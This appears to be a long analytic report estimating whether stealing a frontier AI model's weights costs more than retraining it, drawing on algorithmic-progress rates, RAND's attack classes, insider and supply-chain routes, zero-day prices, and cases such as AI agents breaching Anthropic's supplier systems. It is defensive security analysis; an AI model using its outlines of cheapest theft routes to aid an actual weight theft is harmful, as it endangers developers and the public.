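ability = min(Q, T) × T

T is the computation used in training and Q is the quality of the best methods. If Q rises from 100 to 200, a company with T = 1,000 doubles the ability of its models. A group with T = 50 gains nothing, because it doesn't have enough computation to make full use of even the older methods. The paper also offers an explanation that is less discouraging for small developers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept making the runs larger, in which case they might find methods for small runs if they had to.

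Direct measurements of the least computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability suggest much faster progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average using subjective weights fell about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

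Scher's "catch-up" rate is conceptually the closest of these measures to what a projection of R needs, because it concerns rivals trying to match an existing model. But it probably includes a good deal of distillation, which counts under S. Ho's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the older model BERT while using 3 per cent of its training computation. That 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train BERT, so a rival without access to a stronger model's answers could not expect the same saving.

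*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reaches an intermediate figure using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, or a little under fivefold a year when spread over the whole period of about two and a half years. Progress shared by the whole field contributed a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 a year, and much of the rest came from methods particular to one company. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others. A developer estimating R for a particular rival therefore needs to know how good that rival's methods are, which it can't learn from an industry-wide rate.

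Ho's current best guess is a = 10, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he says these numbers might change from day to day. He also warns that comparing two individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation, which would imply a yearly gain by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

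Because a is so uncertain, the value to assume depends on the purpose. A high value makes R fall quickly and the cost benchmark easy to meet, so a developer that wants to show it will meet the benchmark should assume a low value, such as 2 or 3. Someone estimating how soon other actors could train a model of similar ability should also consider 10 or 20.

### The 13-fold fall in the price of using AI

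A different figure, from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), has received far more attention. They calculated that the cost of getting an AI model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

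This is the cost of running a model, and it should not go into a projection of R. A company can make its model cheap to run by making it small, but it may spend heavily on training to make the small model good enough, or train a large model first and distil it. Prices also fall when competitors cut their profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest this is one reason the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year after two years.

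*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of achieving a fixed score falls somewhat more slowly, between fivefold and tenfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown for open-weight models, where profit margins matter less. In that breakdown, cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms by a factor of about 3. The algorithmic factor is close to Ho's 2024 figure for training. This agreement gives some support to the slower estimates of a, but it does not justify using 13 as a rate for training costs.

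### A formula and an example

If h and a stay constant, the cost of training a model of fixed ability t years from now is

R(t) = R(0) / (h × a)^t

A rival in a year's time will need fewer operations and will pay less for each one, so the two gains multiply. With h at 1.49 and a at 2.7, their product is about 4.

Suppose a model would cost $500 million to reproduce today, roughly what Grok 4's final run cost in 2025, and that stealing it would cost $60 million. The developer fails the cost benchmark by a wide margin. If R falls fourfold a year, it will be $125 million after one year, $31 million after two and $8 million after three. As long as A stays at $60 million, the developer starts to pass after

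t = ln(R(0) / A) / ln(h × a) = ln(8.33) / ln(4) ≈ 1.5 years

The cost of stealing the model, A, will probably fall too as attackers' tools improve. If A halves every year, the ratio of R to A falls only twofold a year, and the developer has to wait ln(8.33) / ln(2), or about 3.1 years, to pass the test. If A also fell fourfold a year, the developer would never pass.

The result depends heavily on a. The following table keeps h at 1.49 and A at $60 million.

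| a | Basis | Time until R falls below A | R after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 1.9 years | $51 million |
| 2.7 | Statistical fit to models from 2012 to 2023 | 1.5 years | $31 million |
| 10 | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 0.8 years | $2.3 million |
| 20 | Scher's forecast of catch-up progress | 0.6 years | $0.6 million |

The waiting times differ by a factor of three, but the values of R after two years differ by a factor of about 90, so projecting roughly when a developer will pass is much easier than projecting what training a model with the same ability will cost a few years later. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within half a year for around $13 million, which suggests that the lower rows of the table are not absurd, although Grok 4 was probably unusually easy to match so cheaply.

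The formula also treats all of R as computing, but salaries do not fall fourfold a year. If staff add 40 per cent to the computing bill, as in the three cases above, the $500 million consists of about $357 million for computing and $143 million for staff. If the staff cost stayed the same, R would never drop below $143 million, and a developer whose weights cost $60 million to steal would never pass. But a later team needs fewer people, because the methods have become common knowledge and the software is better. The actual decline in R is therefore somewhere between these two extremes, which is another reason for a developer to assume a slow decline.

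A leak can also make R drop suddenly. A rival that steals a year's worth of algorithmic progress immediately divides its training cost by a. If a is 2.7, a run that would have cost it $500 million now costs about $185 million.

### An easier test that is worth less to pass

Falling training costs make the benchmark easier to meet for a model that already exists, which can be mistaken for an improvement in security. In the example, the developer begins to pass after 18 months without changing its defences, because the cost of training a model with the same ability has fallen by 88 per cent.

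The difference shows up in the access barrier, which is the lowest of A, R and S. The next table assumes that the cost of training falls fourfold each year and that no cheaper substitute exists.

| Years from now | R | Barrier if A stays at $60 million | Barrier if A halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 1 | $125 million | $60 million | $30 million |
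| 2 | $31 million | $31 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $8 million | $8 million | $7.5 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

While the developer fails the test, theft is the cheapest route to the ability, so A sets the barrier. Once the developer passes, R sets the barrier, and more spending on security cannot raise it. In the last column, the developer first passes at 3.1 years, but passing protects very little by then because the ability costs only about $7 million by either route.

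If the developer had raised A to $600 million at the start, it would have passed the test from the first day. Instead of $60 million, the barrier would have been $500 million at the start and $125 million after a year. From 18 months onwards, the expensive defences would have made no difference to anyone choosing by cost alone. Better security therefore gives the developer a delay, which is worth most just after it finishes a new model.

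The decline in R affects governments as well as companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of algorithmic progress of 3- to 60-fold a year, considers what happens to rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, even if the original weights were perfectly guarded.

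### What each new model does to the test

For the newest model, R moves the other way. *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates are roughly consistent, because if a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, a fivefold increase in computation raises the cost about 3.4-fold. Cost growth seems to have sped up, since Cottier and colleagues measured it at 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

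If a final run costs about $1 billion in late 2026, 3.5-fold annual growth would raise that to $3.5 billion a year later and $12 billion in late 2028. A, the cost of stealing the weights, must rise as fast for a developer to keep passing. Counting only the final run, a developer whose weights would cost $1.2 billion to steal would pass by 20 per cent in late 2026. A year later, with the same defences, it would fail because the final run would cost almost three times as much as the theft.

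A company usually keeps several models behind the same defences, so a thief who gets in will probably take the best one. The company's older models may meet the benchmark comfortably while the newest fails it. If the company says it meets the benchmark without naming a model and a date, nobody can tell what it is claiming.

The growth rate is an average, and individual models depart from it. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The recent part of the trend is the least certain, because there are few public estimates for models from the past year. Spending on all computing, including the computing that serves customers, gives the trend some support. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even so, a $12 billion training run would take almost a quarter of what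 OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026, and budgets would have to grow much more before a company could afford several such runs.

A developer can project the cost of training its own models from its data centre plans rather than from the trend. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so a company already has a fair idea of the largest training run it will be able to carry out in 2028. It could use that estimate to set its target for A before the model exists.

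### Wider access and a higher frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More actors can afford a model of a given performance (the access effect), and every actor can get more performance from its existing budget (the performance effect). Because of the performance effect, large investors can keep reaching new abilities first even while the old ones spread.

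Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower can spend $10 million. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the follower can train an equivalent of today's leading model in about 3.3 years. If it improves fifteenfold a year, as Ho's best guess implies, the follower will need 1.7 years. In either case, the leader will have a better model by then, because its $1 billion will also buy more each year and it will probably be spending more than $1 billion.

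The results of Mertens and colleagues fit this account. They found that computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, where the top models' training computation grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help large runs most, leaders gain more than followers from the same discovery, and the access effect is weaker than a single value of *a* would suggest.

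For the cost benchmark, the distinction helps identify what the leader loses in a theft, which is its head start. In the example, the follower has to wait between 1.7 and 3.3 years to reach the leader's current ability. A successful theft eliminates that wait, but the follower then falls behind again unless it can keep stealing models or afford to train at the leader's scale.

How much the delay helps depends on the ability. Some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can help an untrained person make a pathogen will still be able to do so in three years, even if better models exist by then. The access effect means that more actors will eventually be able to train such a model, so secure weights can only give governments time to prepare. Having the better model matters more when an attacker and a defender both use models. A defender who can use the newest model to find and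 repair flaws in its software is at less risk from an attacker whose model is two years old, so the developer's main task is to keep the attacker from getting the current model.

### When running a model costs more than training it

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a reason to doubt that R for new models will keep rising. He wrote it when reports suggested that companies were getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI had just shown with o1 that a model could also get better results by using more inference, which is the computation used to produce answers.

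In the first of Ord's two cases, training stays at about GPT-4's level and companies run the extra inference when customers use the model. Ord uses a rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in inference improves answers about as much as a 25-fold increase in training. GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, so matching the improved answers through training alone would cost about $1 billion. Someone who stole a GPT-4-level model would save only the $40 million and would still have to pay for all the inference. That saving would also fall by a factor of about four each year as training got cheaper.

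High running costs do not by themselves reduce the dollars a thief saves. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $100 million to steal. Stealing the weights cuts the total bill from $1.05 billion to $150 million for an actor that plans to spend $50 million on running the model, and from $6 billion to $5.1 billion for one that plans to spend $5 billion. Both save $900 million, although the second may care less about it. The dollar saving shrinks in Ord's first case because training costs have stopped growing, and the argument depends on that assumption.

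Training computation has not levelled off so far. *Trends in AI* still shows it growing fivefold a year. GPT-5 came closest to the future Ord described. Epoch AI explained in September 2025 that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more training computation again.

Ord was right that running costs would become much more important. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises between 3- and 18-fold each year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score falls. If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's training budget in 2025, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the company spent more than six times as much serving its models as it did on the runs that produced them. A thief trying to take over Anthropic's business would then have faced mostly running costs, as Ord predicted. The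 comparison supports Ord less if the thief would otherwise have had to pay for the experiments too, because theft might then have saved it more than a year's running costs.

In the other case in Ord's paper, companies use inference to train better models. He explains it with AlphaGo Zero, a system that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. The network first suggested moves by something like intuition. A search program then used the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which produced much better play but took much more computation. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of that search, so that it could find similar moves almost at once without searching, and then repeated the whole process.

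Companies now do something similar with language models when they let a model attempt problems many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. This makes theft more attractive, because the developer pays for all the attempts and the thief gets weights that already contain what the model learned from them. Ord considers the consequences of this case more ambiguous than those of the first, but the effect on the cost benchmark is fairly clear. Inference during training is part of R, so a developer that does more of it has to make its weights more expensive to steal.

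In 2026 companies do both, so Ord's argument is somewhat reassuring about a thief that wants to compete for the developer's customers, but not about one that needs only a few thousand answers. A thief that wants to compete also cannot count on its running costs falling 13-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from newer and smaller models, which the thief does not have. With an old set of weights, it benefits only from cheaper chips and better software for running the weights.

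## Estimating what a theft would cost

A developer can check an estimate of R against the market prices of chips and electricity. It has much less evidence for estimating A, because thieves do not disclose what they spend. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No outsider knows what it would cost to steal the weights of a current frontier model, but the budgets of likely attackers, the prices of their tools and a few recent cases narrow the range somewhat. The figures here cover only direct spending and exclude sanctions, exposure and the loss of tools that an attack reveals.

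### RAND's five classes of attack

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity according to the staff, time, money and prior access behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget up to | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
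| OC3 | Major criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access to the organisation instead |
| OC4 | State-sponsored group or foreign intelligence agency | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
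| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same country can appear in more than one row. RAND believes the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. The budgets are rough upper limits, and OC5's is a hundred times OC4's, so an operation could easily fall between the two and fit neither description well.

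The OC4 budget looks tight, since $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would leave little for anything except salaries. RAND's definition leaves unclear whether the budget includes salaries. If it doesn't, and each person costs $150,000 a year, an OC4 operation could cost $25 million including salaries. The OC5 budget has more room, since 1,000 people at the same rate for three years would use $450 million of the $1 billion.

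### What the budgets leave out

An intelligence agency begins an operation with trained staff, tools and existing access to other networks, and the operation's budget includes little of what these cost to develop. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the full price of an attack. States reuse the capabilities they develop, so one more attack costs much less than developing everything from scratch.

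The standing costs are large. RAND cites a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and alleged North Korean spending of $400 million to $800 million. It also cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Dividing $3.7 billion by 231 gives about $16 million per operation. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different years and agencies, but it suggests that a cyber power's full cost per operation could be well above what it spends directly on a typical one.

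For the cost benchmark, A should usually include only the extra cost of the theft. An agency deciding whether to steal a model has already paid for its infrastructure and cannot get that money back by training a model instead. For the same reason, R is low for an AI company that already owns its chips. The test is therefore hardest for a developer to pass against a state with a large intelligence service and no AI industry, because such a state can steal cheaply but train only at great expense.

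The developer's own government is another special case. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly. It expects companies to find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A could be very low for such a service because it can use state power instead of money.

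### What the test demands

If a developer's defences stop OC4 attacks but nothing larger, it knows only that a theft would cost more than about $10 million. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, nearly eight times as much, so to pass the test for that model the developer would also have to defeat operations with budgets far above OC4's. RAND's security levels offer no intermediate target, because SL4 corresponds to OC4 and the next level, SL5, corresponds to OC5. The developer would have to aim for SL5 or estimate for itself where between the two levels its defences fall.

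Frontier models of late 2026 may need more than SL5. In the three cases above, defences that stop a $1 billion operation meet the test against the leading AI company, whose R is $0.8 billion, but not necessarily against the company that rents its chips or the state-backed newcomer. The newcomer, the only one of the three likely to mount an OC5 operation, has the highest R, at $25 billion. Read literally, the cost benchmark would require the developer to withstand an operation 25 times as expensive as the largest in RAND's scheme.

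Counting failed attempts narrows this gap, because an operation that costs $1 billion and succeeds one time in ten has an A of $10 billion. A developer might reply, probably correctly, that no government would spend $25 billion on a single theft. But then the weights are safe because the attacker's budget is limited, and comparing A with R adds nothing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five definitions in 2026 with the dollar amounts unchanged. Over roughly the same period, the cost of a leading model's final training run rose from about $40 million for GPT-4 to about $1 billion. A company that could stop an OC5 attack would have passed the test by a wide margin in 2023, but the same defences would now be borderline.

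### The cheapest route

RAND lists 38 methods that could contribute to a theft of weights and groups them into nine categories, which include software flaws, stolen credentials, physical entry, suppliers and the recruitment of staff. Strong protection against one category does nothing about the others. A real operation usually combines several methods, so the costs of the steps along one route add up, but the attacker needs only one route to work:

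A = the lowest, over all routes, of the total cost of the steps on that route

The table gives invented costs for a state attacking one developer, counting failed attempts.

| Route | Original defences | After limits on who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | $120 million | $120 million |
| A supplier's software | $40 million | $40 million |
| An insider | $4 million | $60 million |
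| Physical entry to a data centre | $300 million | $300 million |
| **A** | **$4 million** | **$40 million** |

With the original defences, A, the cost of the cheapest route, is $4 million, so the model, which cost $78 million to train, fails the test. A developer that used the average cost of all routes, $116 million, would wrongly conclude that it passes. Spending more on guards and fences would raise the average without changing A. Limiting who can read the weights raises A to $40 million, but the model still fails because the supplier's software is then the cheapest route.

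Attacking a supplier can be a cheap way to steal because it can give access to many customers at once. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo describes an operation that began in 2019 and was probably the work of a Russian espionage group. The attackers tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds, which gave them hidden access to 18,000 organisations. They targeted more than 200 of these, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months. Nobody has published the cost of the operation, but the attackers could spread most of the initial expense over 200 valuable targets. If the operation had cost $100 million, that would have been $500,000 per target.

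A developer can price only the routes it has thought of, so its estimate of A is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. RAND expects capable states to have methods that outside experts have never seen, some of which may stay secret for years. Its experts also agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, the attackers who matter most when a model is expensive.

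The price of a tool can also understate the cost of a theft. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device. But taking over an ordinary office computer is only one step, because that computer should not be able to read the weights. The cost of the remaining steps depends on how well the developer has separated its staff's computers from the systems that hold the model.

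### Insiders

RAND places insiders in OC3 with the major criminal groups because insiders already have access that an outsider would have to pay for, even though they usually have far less money and expertise than those groups. An insider who steals out of conviction or for their own benefit needs no payment. Even a large bribe is small compared with the cost of a training run. Ten years' pay for a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, at the $350,000 a year that Epoch AI reports, would be $3.5 million, or 0.35% of the cost of a $1 billion run.

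Nevo uses a simple calculation to show how the risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and their chief executive is 98 per cent confident that any given one of them won't. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, the executive would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of each employee. With only five people at 98 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent. Nevo chose the 98 per cent to illustrate how far anyone can trust colleagues and did not derive it from data on actual thefts, but the calculation is still a good reason to cut the number of people with access.

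The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and later founded his own company. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

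In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge later acquitted him of the espionage charges, finding too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. As of October 2026 Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over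 US AI trade-secret theft*.

The copying must have cost Ding almost nothing, because he used his work access and an ordinary cloud account. Even the restitution and fine together come to less than $200,000, about 0.25% of GPT-4's reported training cost. The theft went on for most of a year, though the judge considered it feeble.

Ding took documents, however, and a company can restrict access to its weights much more tightly than to its engineers' design notes. If three people have to approve any copy of the weights, a briber has to win over all three, and each approach is another chance for somebody to report it. The case is strong evidence that an insider can take a company's methods for almost nothing, which lowers R for whoever receives them. It is much weaker evidence about the weights of a company that has restricted access properly, though it is a warning to one that has not.

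### The price of unknown flaws

Most of what goes into a theft has no market price. An exception is the zero-day, a software flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, which attackers can buy or find themselves. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative cost of buying or developing one that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser.

At $500,000 each, zero-days account for only a small part of the A that the test requires. An operation that used five would spend $2.5 million on them, a quarter of the OC4 budget. It would take 156 zero-days to reach $78 million and 2,000 to reach $1 billion. A developer that wants A to exceed R therefore has to make the attacker spend heavily on other things, such as skilled labour, physical access and staying hidden for a long time.

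Using the market price also overestimates the cost for some attackers. Nevo points out that states can get zero-days without buying them. Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. The rules also set severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. A capable attacker can instead break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software companies and get a steady supply of new ones.

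Chrome may also be a poor guide because its developers have spent years making it hard to attack, while the software that runs AI models has had much less scrutiny. Nevo considers machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. The firmware on AI chips (the low-level code that controls them) is usually unaudited, and the documentation for some widely used tools warns against relying on them in a secure environment. If an attacker can use a flaw in one of those tools instead, the price of a Chrome flaw overstates the cost of that step.

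Zero-day prices are most useful for checking an estimate. If a developer puts A at $500 million but its own security team can describe a way to steal the model using four zero-day flaws and a few months of work, the estimate is probably too high.

### Stuxnet's billion dollars

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen to around $1 billion, about what Stuxnet cost, the cyberattack that Brundage compared training costs with.

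The Stuxnet figure is weak, though. Brundage gives it only as a reported figure, and the United States and Israel have never published what the operation cost, so any total is an outsider's estimate. It is also unclear what the total covers. It might include only the software and the people who wrote it, or also the intelligence work, the test equipment and a share of the agencies' standing costs, and this choice could easily change the total several-fold. The figure matches RAND's ceiling for OC5, but the experts RAND consulted could have had the same reports in mind, so the match may not be independent support.

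Even an exact figure for the attack in Iran would not help a developer much in estimating A. The attackers had to get into an isolated plant, understand its industrial controls and damage its equipment without being detected. Someone stealing weights has to copy a file and get it out. Some of the same skills would help, but there is no reason to expect the two operations to cost the same.

Stuxnet suggests how much a state may be willing to spend on a cyber operation it considers vital, but A depends on how much the attacker needs to spend. A state prepared to pay $1 billion for a model will still take a $4 million route if it finds one. Brundage's comparison is best taken as a reason to think that governments could consider an expensive model worth a very large operation, but it doesn't show that they would need one.

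### AI and the price of an attack

RAND defines its classes by human effort, and AI is making some of that effort much cheaper. The clearest price available for 2026 is roughly $1,000, the cost of using GLM 5.3 to turn a Firefox security fix into a working attack. That equals the entire budget of an OC1 operation. But a developer that updates its software quickly would be exposed to such an attack only briefly.

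Finding new flaws matters more for the theft of weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of weaknesses in "every major operating system and web browser", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Mythos AI can spot weaknesses in almost every computer on earth*. Security researchers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, felt "vertigo" after trying Mythos on their own code, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) reported. If one model can find thousands of flaws, the cost of finding some kinds must have fallen a long way. It is hard to say how far, because a count of flaws does not give the cost of finding each one, and many of them may be useless for reaching a model's weights.

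Defenders can use the same tools. When Mozilla finds and fixes a flaw in Firefox, attackers who knew about it can no longer rely on it. If defenders search first and install fixes promptly, the remaining flaws could become rarer and more expensive. The effect on A therefore depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly companies update their software. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it feared criminals would get hold of it, and that decision probably gave defenders a head start.

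AI also lets a small team do more. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites over several weeks. OC2 likewise assumes one person working for several weeks. But the campaign had more than 1,200 targets, so more than nine in ten attempts may have failed, and it is unclear how much data the hacker took. Business websites are also far easier targets than a well-run system for storing weights.

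A developer should therefore be careful with RAND's dollar figures. Suppose an OC4 operation has a wage bill of $15 million for its 100 people. If AI agents could do the work of 90 of them equally well at a tenth of the cost, the bill would fall to less than $3 million. Poorer attackers could then overcome defences that RAND expects only OC4 attackers to overcome. Whether agents could do this work against a strong defence is unknown.

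### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The test was part of a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems.

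Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code, or customers' conversations with Claude. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

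By Anthropic's account, the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. They needed less than 12 hours to read internal messages through its suppliers' software. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer that estimated the cost of entering its business systems from the strength of its own code, rather than from the cheapest route in, would have greatly overestimated it.

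Nobody has published what the exercise cost. The time it took would fit OC1 or OC2, but Cathedral had raised $160 million and built its agents beforehand, so it started with far more resources than an amateur has. As with an intelligence agency, the extra cost of one more attack could be very small despite the large total investment.

The cost of stealing Anthropic's weights is unknown. Researchers who stop once they have proved their point do not establish what the remaining steps would cost, and those steps could account for nearly all of A. An intruder who reached the weights would still have to move a very large file out unnoticed, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed from months to days.

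The systems that Cathedral did reach could still help a thief. Salary records and internal messages might identify unhappy employees with access to the weights, which would make it cheaper to recruit an insider. Messages about advanced models could also reveal methods that lower R.

How much AI lowers the cost of stealing weights depends on which route was cheapest before. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of both software routes by three-quarters. The route through a supplier falls from $40 million to $10 million, and A falls with it for the developer that restricted access to its weights. A stays at $4 million for the developer that did not, because bribing an employee costs the same as before.

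## Counting the diplomatic and operational price of an attack

An attack can impose burdens on the government behind it that don't appear in the operation's budget. If a defender discovers the break-in, the attacker may lose tools and access it had planned to use elsewhere. People who spend a year on one AI company can't work on other targets during that time, and the victim's government may respond with sanctions or harsher measures. Amodei mentioned such burdens in 2023. They are even harder to price than the attack itself, and the evidence that they deter attackers is mixed.

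### Tools and access lost on discovery

RAND argues for counting only the extra cost of one more attack, which leaves out most of what a state spent on developing its tools. Part of that spending still counts, because each time an agency uses a secret flaw, the defenders may find and repair it. The expected cost of each use is therefore the chance of discovery multiplied by what the flaw would have been worth later. In Schechter and Smith's example, a flaw was worth $1.6 million to the thief and each use had a 25 per cent chance of exposing it, so each robbery cost an expected $400,000 in lost opportunities.

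In 2023 Chinese hackers lost something far more valuable, a stolen signing key that let them forge the credentials Microsoft's systems use to recognise customers. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using the key that May to read the email of US officials. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the key combined with a second flaw to open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, nine days after the State Department noticed the intrusion, and almost at once saw the group fall back on phishing, sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up their passwords.

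The group may have had less to lose by using the key than this suggests, if it expected the key to stop working soon. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021.

Losing equipment can also make a group's next operation easier to catch. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's network forced the group to use simpler infrastructure in 2023, which investigators could identify more easily once they knew about the attack. But exposure seldom stops a group. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, describes a group that relied on much the same tools from 2009 until a public report exposed one of them in late 2014. The group then replaced many of its tools but kept using some that the report had revealed.

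### Teams kept from other targets

States seem to have plenty of resources for OC4 operations, although Amodei thought they had few to spare for such attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for a top cyber power. At 100 people each, 100 operations would occupy 10,000 people. In testimony cited by RAND, the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so 10,000 would be about 6 per cent of them. Most of the rest probably lack the skills for an OC4 operation, which also needs people who can recruit informants or get into buildings.

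An agency that adds an operation gives up the least valuable one it would otherwise have run. Suppose the least valuable of its 100 operations costs $10 million and produces intelligence worth $12 million. Dropping it to attack an AI company would lose the agency a net $2 million, however valuable the other 99 are. That would add a fifth to the cost of a $10 million theft.

OC5 operations are much scarcer. If an agency can run only five at a time, and the fifth costs $1 billion and is worth $1.5 billion, giving it up to steal a model loses the agency $500 million. Scarcity therefore adds little to the cost of robbing a weakly defended company, but it may add a lot if the defences are good enough to require an OC5 operation. These numbers are invented, and no agency publishes the list needed to replace them with real ones.

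AI could make expert teams less scarce. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, names the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects people predicted. Training them is also expensive. RAND reports that the Pentagon set aside $2.6 billion for it in 2020. If AI agents can do much of the experts' work, an agency can attack an AI company without dropping other work it cares about.

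### Penalties and the chance of blame

A government that learns who stole from one of its companies can indict the people responsible, sanction the organisations behind them, expel diplomats, restrict trade or retaliate with an attack of its own. The thief faces these consequences only if somebody detects the theft, establishes who did it (attribution) and persuades the government to act.

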